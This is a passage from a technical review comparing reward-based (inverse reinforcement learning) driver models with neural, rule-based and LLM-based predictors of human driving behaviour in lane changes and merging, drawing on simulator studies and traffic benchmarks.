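An ego car needs such safeguards less often if its driver model predicts people well. Many tests of reward-based models compare them only with simpler reward-based models. Sun and colleagues, for example, measured their gain at the roundabouts against a model with a single shared reward. Their comparison shows the value of a range of rewards, but not whether reward-based models predict drivers better than alternatives such as neural networks trained on hundreds of thousands of traffic scenes. Neither approach is clearly better yet, largely because researchers have tested the two on different roads and with different scores.

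### A published reward model on real lane changes

Siebinga and colleagues distinguish which manoeuvre a driver makes (tactical behaviour) from how the driver carries it out (operational behaviour). They used this distinction to test Sadigh and colleagues' 2018 IRL driver model, which nobody had checked against recorded traffic. Its reward has four features: deviation from the desired speed, position in the lane, closeness to the road edge and closeness to another car.

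The study used all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from 57 of the 60 highD recordings. It left out changes to the right because German drivers must move back when the right lane is free, and the reward has no feature for that rule. It learned a separate set of reward weights for each lane change. A simulated driver with those weights then drove in the same scene and was given the exact future paths of the surrounding cars.

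Learning failed for 2,302 of the lane changes. In nearly all of these, the procedure was moving toward rewarding the driver for deviating from the desired speed, which made Levine and Koltun's formula break down. Siebinga and colleagues had set the desired speed to the highest speed in each recording, so a driver stuck behind a lorry is below it most of the time and can appear to prefer going slowly. The other 3,279 simulated drivers behaved as follows.

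| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human did | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

The model reproduced only 24% of the lane changes if the failed cases count against it. Even its successful lane changes were riskier than the originals. When they crossed the line, the human drivers were on average about five seconds from hitting the car ahead at current speeds, while the simulated drivers were about two seconds away (both figures are converted from average inverse times).

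Many of the crashes happen because the closeness penalty covers a fixed area around each car. A person who overtakes normally by moving into a busy left lane enters one of these areas, and the learning procedure can fit this behaviour only by giving closeness a low weight. A simulated driver with that weight still has no reason to enter the left lane, where there is some penalty, so it stays behind the slower vehicle. The low weight then does too little to stop it from running into that vehicle. More recordings of the same driver wouldn't fix this, because the problem is how the feature measures closeness. Siebinga and colleagues suggest replacing distance with time to collision.

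Several choices in the test made the result worse than necessary. The simulated drivers planned only five frames ahead, which is 0.2 seconds at 25 frames a second. Given the test's limit on sideways acceleration, a car that is driving straight can move only about 3 centimetres sideways in that time, so no plan could bring it close to the next lane. The weights could be positive or negative, and restricting their signs might have prevented many of the failures. Each set of weights also came from a single lane change. Finally, the learning step assumed that drivers control their speed directly, while the simulated drivers controlled acceleration. Skalse and Abate showed that this kind of mismatch can badly distort an inferred reward.

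The 40.2% therefore applies to one replicated model with a very short horizon, not to IRL in general. That model also predicted only the best action under one reward, whereas a probabilistic model would spread its forecast over several actions. The test didn't measure false alarms either, because every scene contained a lane change, so a model that always changed lanes would have scored 100%. Siebinga and colleagues ran no other kind of predictor on the same scenes, so the test can't show that a neural network would have done better.

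### How an average error hides a crash

The usual score, average distance from the true path, would have missed much of this. Suppose a driver passes a lorry with half a metre to spare. A forecast that puts the car 0.6 metres too close to the lorry predicts a crash, but its average error is 0.6 metres. Another forecast has the driver change lanes correctly but one second early. If the lanes are 4 metres apart and the change takes four seconds, the average sideways error over the whole period is 0.8 metres. The forecast with the crash gets the better score, although an ego car relying on it might brake hard for a collision that would not happen.

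Siebinga and colleagues make this criticism of the merging results of Schwarting and colleagues, who reported squared position errors. The criticism applies equally to most error figures for car-following and roundabouts, and to neural forecasters.

### When two people merge

In recorded traffic, researchers can't choose where the cars start, so they can't easily separate a driver's preferences from the situation. For *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) therefore had nine pairs of people merge on a screen. The two cars always started on course to collide, neither had right of way, and the drivers could only accelerate or brake. Each pair drove 11 starting situations ten times each, for a total of 990 merges, 28 of which ended in a collision.

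The starting situation determined most of the outcomes. In five of the ten unequal situations, the same car went first every time, whoever was driving, and in a sixth there was one exception. According to the fitted model, each extra metre by which a car would arrive ahead roughly tripled its odds of going first. The difference between the two most dissimilar pairs of people affected those odds only as much as a lead of about 1.2 metres.

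Any method that infers courtesy from who gives way has a serious problem, because drivers may give way only because of their position. Siebinga and colleagues point to an earlier study that labelled drivers "rude" if they overtook a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed down, although many of them may just have been ahead of or behind that car. A likelihood that includes the situation corrects for this, but an ego car that uses one will learn little about the driver from many of its encounters.

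People probably differ more than this experiment showed, though. The researchers told everyone to keep their initial speed, and the steering wheel vibrated if they didn't, so all the drivers had the same goal and none had a reason to hurry. Each person also merged 110 times with the same partner, at roughly 35 km/h, and could learn what to expect.

The speed records also conflict with how most reward models work. People picked a level of acceleration, held it, and changed it abruptly when something made them reconsider. A driver who continuously minimised squared deviations from a desired speed would produce smooth curves. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep it until it no longer is, rather than continuously optimising, even noisily. Drivers could still use a reward function, but only when they choose a new plan. This pattern is another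 reason for an ego car to update its belief once per decision rather than once per frame.

### A threshold for risk

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, built a model on this idea. Each simulated driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car will be over the next few seconds, and uses them to compute the probability of a collision. The driver keeps the plan until the perceived risk rises above a personal threshold, then makes a new plan that brings the risk back down. A second, lower threshold determines when the driver returns to normal driving. The simulated drivers predict where the other car is going without estimating what its driver wants.

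With two thresholds per driver, the model reproduced the stepwise acceleration and much of the difference between people. In pair 7, the left driver hardly reacted and the right driver did most of the adjusting. Their fitted upper thresholds were 0.74 for the left driver and 0.52 for the right. The simulated pairs collided in 29 of 990 merges, almost exactly as often as the humans, and left an average gap of 4.8 metres, compared with 4.5 for the humans. But sometimes a simulated driver misjudged the other car and braked to a standstill, which no human did.

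These close matches are partly due to how the model was fitted. Siebinga and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same trials they later compared with the simulations, and set ten other parameters by hand. The model also uses rewards, since a driver who needs a new plan picks the one that best balances comfort and speed. It differs from the usual reward model mainly in when the driver optimises.

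The model has been harder to extend to a real motorway layout. Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework*, added steering, a second lane and right of way. They ran 900 simulated merges in nine starting situations and compared them with an earlier simulator study. As with people, the merging car went first more often when the initial gap was larger and less often when the speed difference was larger. But in three of the nine situations, the share of merges in which it went first differed substantially from the human data. The comparison is rough because the people in the earlier study made a single decision and did not interact with another driver. Siebinga and colleagues note a lack of recorded merges between just two cars, which would also be needed to compare merging models fairly.

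### Language models in the same task

In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (April 2026), Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov gave the two-car merging task to two large language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded by newer models. Once a second, each simulated driver received a text description of both cars' speeds and positions and returned accelerations for the next four seconds. Two copies of the same model drove against each other, without any training on the human data.

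| | Humans | Risk-threshold model | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 990 | 990 | 110 | 110 |
| Collisions | 2.8% | 2.9% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Car that would arrive ahead | More likely to go first | More likely | More likely | More likely |
| Faster car, for the same lead | Less likely to go first | Less likely, but a weaker effect | No clear effect | More likely |
| Fitted to these human trials | | Yes | No | No |

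Both language models produced the human pattern of holding an acceleration and then changing it, although prompting them for a new plan only once a second may encourage this. o3 was far too careful, leaving an average gap of 9.3 metres compared with the humans' 3.9. (The 2024 paper gives 4.5 metres for the same human trials, so gaps from the two papers aren't comparable.) Gemini's average gap matched the human one almost to the centimetre, but that average excludes the one in four merges that ended in a crash.

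The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Mohammad and colleagues stopped reminding o3 of its previous plan, it began to respond to relative speed as people do. The same change made Gemini's driving less human by most of their measures, though Gemini crashed less often. Deleting the instruction to behave like a human cut Gemini's collisions to 14.5%. An engineer would therefore have to validate each combination of model and prompt separately. The task also tested only typical human behaviour, and neither model had to imitate a particular person after watching that person drive, as an ego car would need to do.

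### Learning a style without a reward

Imitation learning can adapt to one driver by adding a hidden style variable. In *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2018) trained three neural networks together. The first drives, and the second, the critic, learns to distinguish that driving from recorded driving. The driving network is trained to make this distinction harder. The critic's score works as a reward, but nobody can read a driver's priorities from it because it comes from a network rather than a sum of named features. The third network uses five seconds of a driver's behavior to assign one of four style codes, which the driving network then uses to continue in that style.

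The recorded drivers were simulated cars on an oval track, driven by IDM in four styles: aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the codes matched the true styles at 0.38, compared with 0.16 for the method's predecessor. A standard classifier trained on the true labels reached 0.95, so five seconds of driving contained nearly all the evidence needed to identify a style. The difficulty was in finding the styles without labels, which researchers also face when they cluster drivers by reward.

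Over 30 seconds, the method stayed closer to the true speeds and positions than the three alternatives did. But it spent 6.1% of the time in collisions and 7.4% off the road, while the drivers it imitated almost never collided or left the road. The training also pushes the network to use all four codes equally often, which would be a poor starting belief on a road where one driver in ten is hurried.

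### Neural simulators and the realism score

Current neural models mostly compete in Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge, where they take one second of recorded traffic and simulate 32 possible eight-second futures for everyone in the scene. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that the realism score measures how probable the recorded behaviour is, given the spread of the simulated futures. The score runs from 0 to 1 and has nine components, which cover motion, distances to other road users and position on the map, with extra weight on collisions.

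SMART-R1, the model Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) present in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, scored 0.7858 for realism and ranked first on the 2025 leaderboard when they submitted it. Much as a language model predicts the next word, it predicts each car's next move from a fixed vocabulary of short movements, using the map and the traffic so far. Pei and colleagues trained it on about 487,000 scenes, first to copy recorded movements and then to maximise the realism score. A final round of copying restored some of the human patterns that the second stage had eroded. Because the model was trained to maximise the score used to rank it, part of its lead may reflect skill at the benchmark rather than closeness to human driving.

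SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator, is the closest thing to a traditional driver model on the benchmark. It scored 0.653 in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), well below the learned models in the same comparison. However, SUMO doesn't learn rewards from recordings, so this is only indirect evidence about IRL. Comparing its score with SMART-R1's is also risky, because SUMO ran on the 2024 version of the benchmark. *RLFTSim* (2026) had to recalculate older results with the 2025 weights, and the newer version adds a measure of red-light violations.

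The simulated drivers in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (July 2026) are closer to reward-based models, because a user can adjust their behaviour through separate reward settings. They scored 0.7145, while SMART-R1 scored 0.7855 in the same table. The paper attributes the gap mainly to collisions and cars leaving the road, as small errors build up over eight seconds. If that is right, the lower score is due more to how the model was trained than to its use of rewards.

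The benchmark doesn't test much of what probabilistic reward models are for. It gives models one second of history, which is very little for learning about an individual driver. Kong and colleagues settled on 15 seconds. Like a replay, the score also can't show how people would have responded to a car that did something else. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* discusses the limits of reducing human-likeness to a single number. More sophisticated models also aren't necessarily more accurate on easy roads. On highD, the constant-speed forecast beat both fitted IDM and imitation learning.

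A fair comparison would test an IRL model with online updates and a current neural forecaster on the same recordings, with the same length of history, and score their predictions of manoeuvres and distances with the same metrics. None of the experiments above did this. The lane-change test didn't include a neural model, the merging experiments didn't include an IRL model, and SUMO was only a loose stand-in for reward-based models.

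### What deployed cars use

Waymo describes simulation as a key part of testing, and wants simulated road users that react realistically rather than replay recordings. The company isn't holding a formal contest in 2026, but on its *Challenges* page it invites researchers to keep submitting models to the leaderboards.

That explains what Waymo wants from simulated drivers in tests. We can't tell from it, or from the companies' accounts of the mispredictions in Phoenix and Las Vegas, which model predicts other drivers on the road or whether any part of that model is an explicit reward. We therefore can't conclude that deployed cars run the models that win on the leaderboard, or that they infer rewards.

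### What an explicit reward adds

A reward function has few parameters. The lane-change model had four weights, whereas the version of SMART that Pei and colleagues built on has seven million parameters. Fitting four weights takes far less data, which matters when a car has three seconds to learn about an unfamiliar driver. However, someone has to choose the reward function's features. A neural forecaster can learn from the map and the recorded traffic that people slow down before a narrow bridge, but a reward model will miss this unless its designer includes a feature for it.

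Engineers can also read the weights, which helps them find mistakes. Siebinga and colleagues could trace crashes to one badly shaped feature, which would be much harder in a network with millions of parameters. But someone who took the weights as a description of people would have concluded that many ordinary German drivers hardly care about collisions.

Predictors without a reward can also adapt to an individual driver. Kuefler and Kochenderfer do this with a style code, and Kong and colleagues use a network that estimates IDM parameters. A reward still has an advantage in new kinds of situations, where a style code has no defined meaning.

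The strongest case for reward models is in predicting how drivers will respond to actions the ego car has not yet taken. A neural network can also make forecasts that depend on the ego car's plan, as in the planner of Mustafa and colleagues, but training on recordings can make those forecasts wrong. Suppose half of all drivers would yield to a merging car. People on the ramp are good at spotting them, perhaps from a nod or a flash of the headlights, and pull out in front of 90% of those who would yield and 10% of those who wouldn't. In the recordings, 90% of drivers therefore yield when someone pulls out. A network trained without data on those signals learns that pulling out works 90% of the time, but it will work only half the time for an ego car that can't detect the signals either.

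A reward model keeps the driver's preferences separate from the ego car's choice, so it can give the correct answer of one half. It does so only if researchers learned the reward distribution from all drivers, not just those someone chose to pull out in front of, and if the model's features describe the new encounter correctly. In the lane-change test, features that described the encounter poorly led to crashes even in the model's own training scene.

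### Combining rewards with human data

Hybrids are meant to keep the advantages of both approaches. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, started with a simple reward: +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. Their simulated cars learned by driving among copies of themselves for the equivalent of about 60 years. Cars trained with this reward alone reached their goals but squeezed aggressively through narrow gaps.

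To make the simulated cars drive more like people, Cornelisse and colleagues trained a small imitation model on recorded driving and penalised the cars for differing from it. The penalty has the same form as the quantity D in the courtesy reward of Wang and colleagues. Suppose that at the merge the imitation model brakes, holds speed and accelerates with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A simulated driver with the same probabilities has a penalty of zero, and one that brakes 98% of the time and takes each of the other actions 1% of the time has a penalty of 0.72. The reward trains the cars to avoid crashes, and the penalty discourages them from abandoning actions that people commonly take.

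The test put one simulated car among recorded road users and counted the collisions it caused. The baseline was SMART, the imitation model that SMART-R1 builds on.

| Method | Human driving used | Runs with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Simple reward only | None | 2.1% |
| Simple reward with imitation penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
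| Simple reward with imitation penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% |

Half an hour of human driving was enough to cut collisions by two-thirds, and more data brought no clear further gain. But the combined method had a lower realism score than SMART with the full dataset, 0.725 compared with 0.755. It may make a car drive more safely among people while predicting those people less well. It also gives every driver the same reward and takes each driver's destination from the recording, but an ego car on a real road wouldn't know other drivers' destinations.

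In another hybrid, by Kong and colleagues, a network infers IDM's parameters and IDM makes the forecast, so an engineer can still inspect the parameters. Li and colleagues use a network only to speed up their merging model. *Interaction-Aware Motion Planning Framework Integrating Internal Driver Models with External Predictions* (2025), also on merging, combines driver models inside the planner with forecasts from outside it, and reports that this lets the planner handle a wider variety of situations. A driver model can represent how someone reacts to the ego car, while an outside forecast can cover behaviour that the model's designer left out. The planner still needs a way to weight the two when they disagree about whether a driver will brake.
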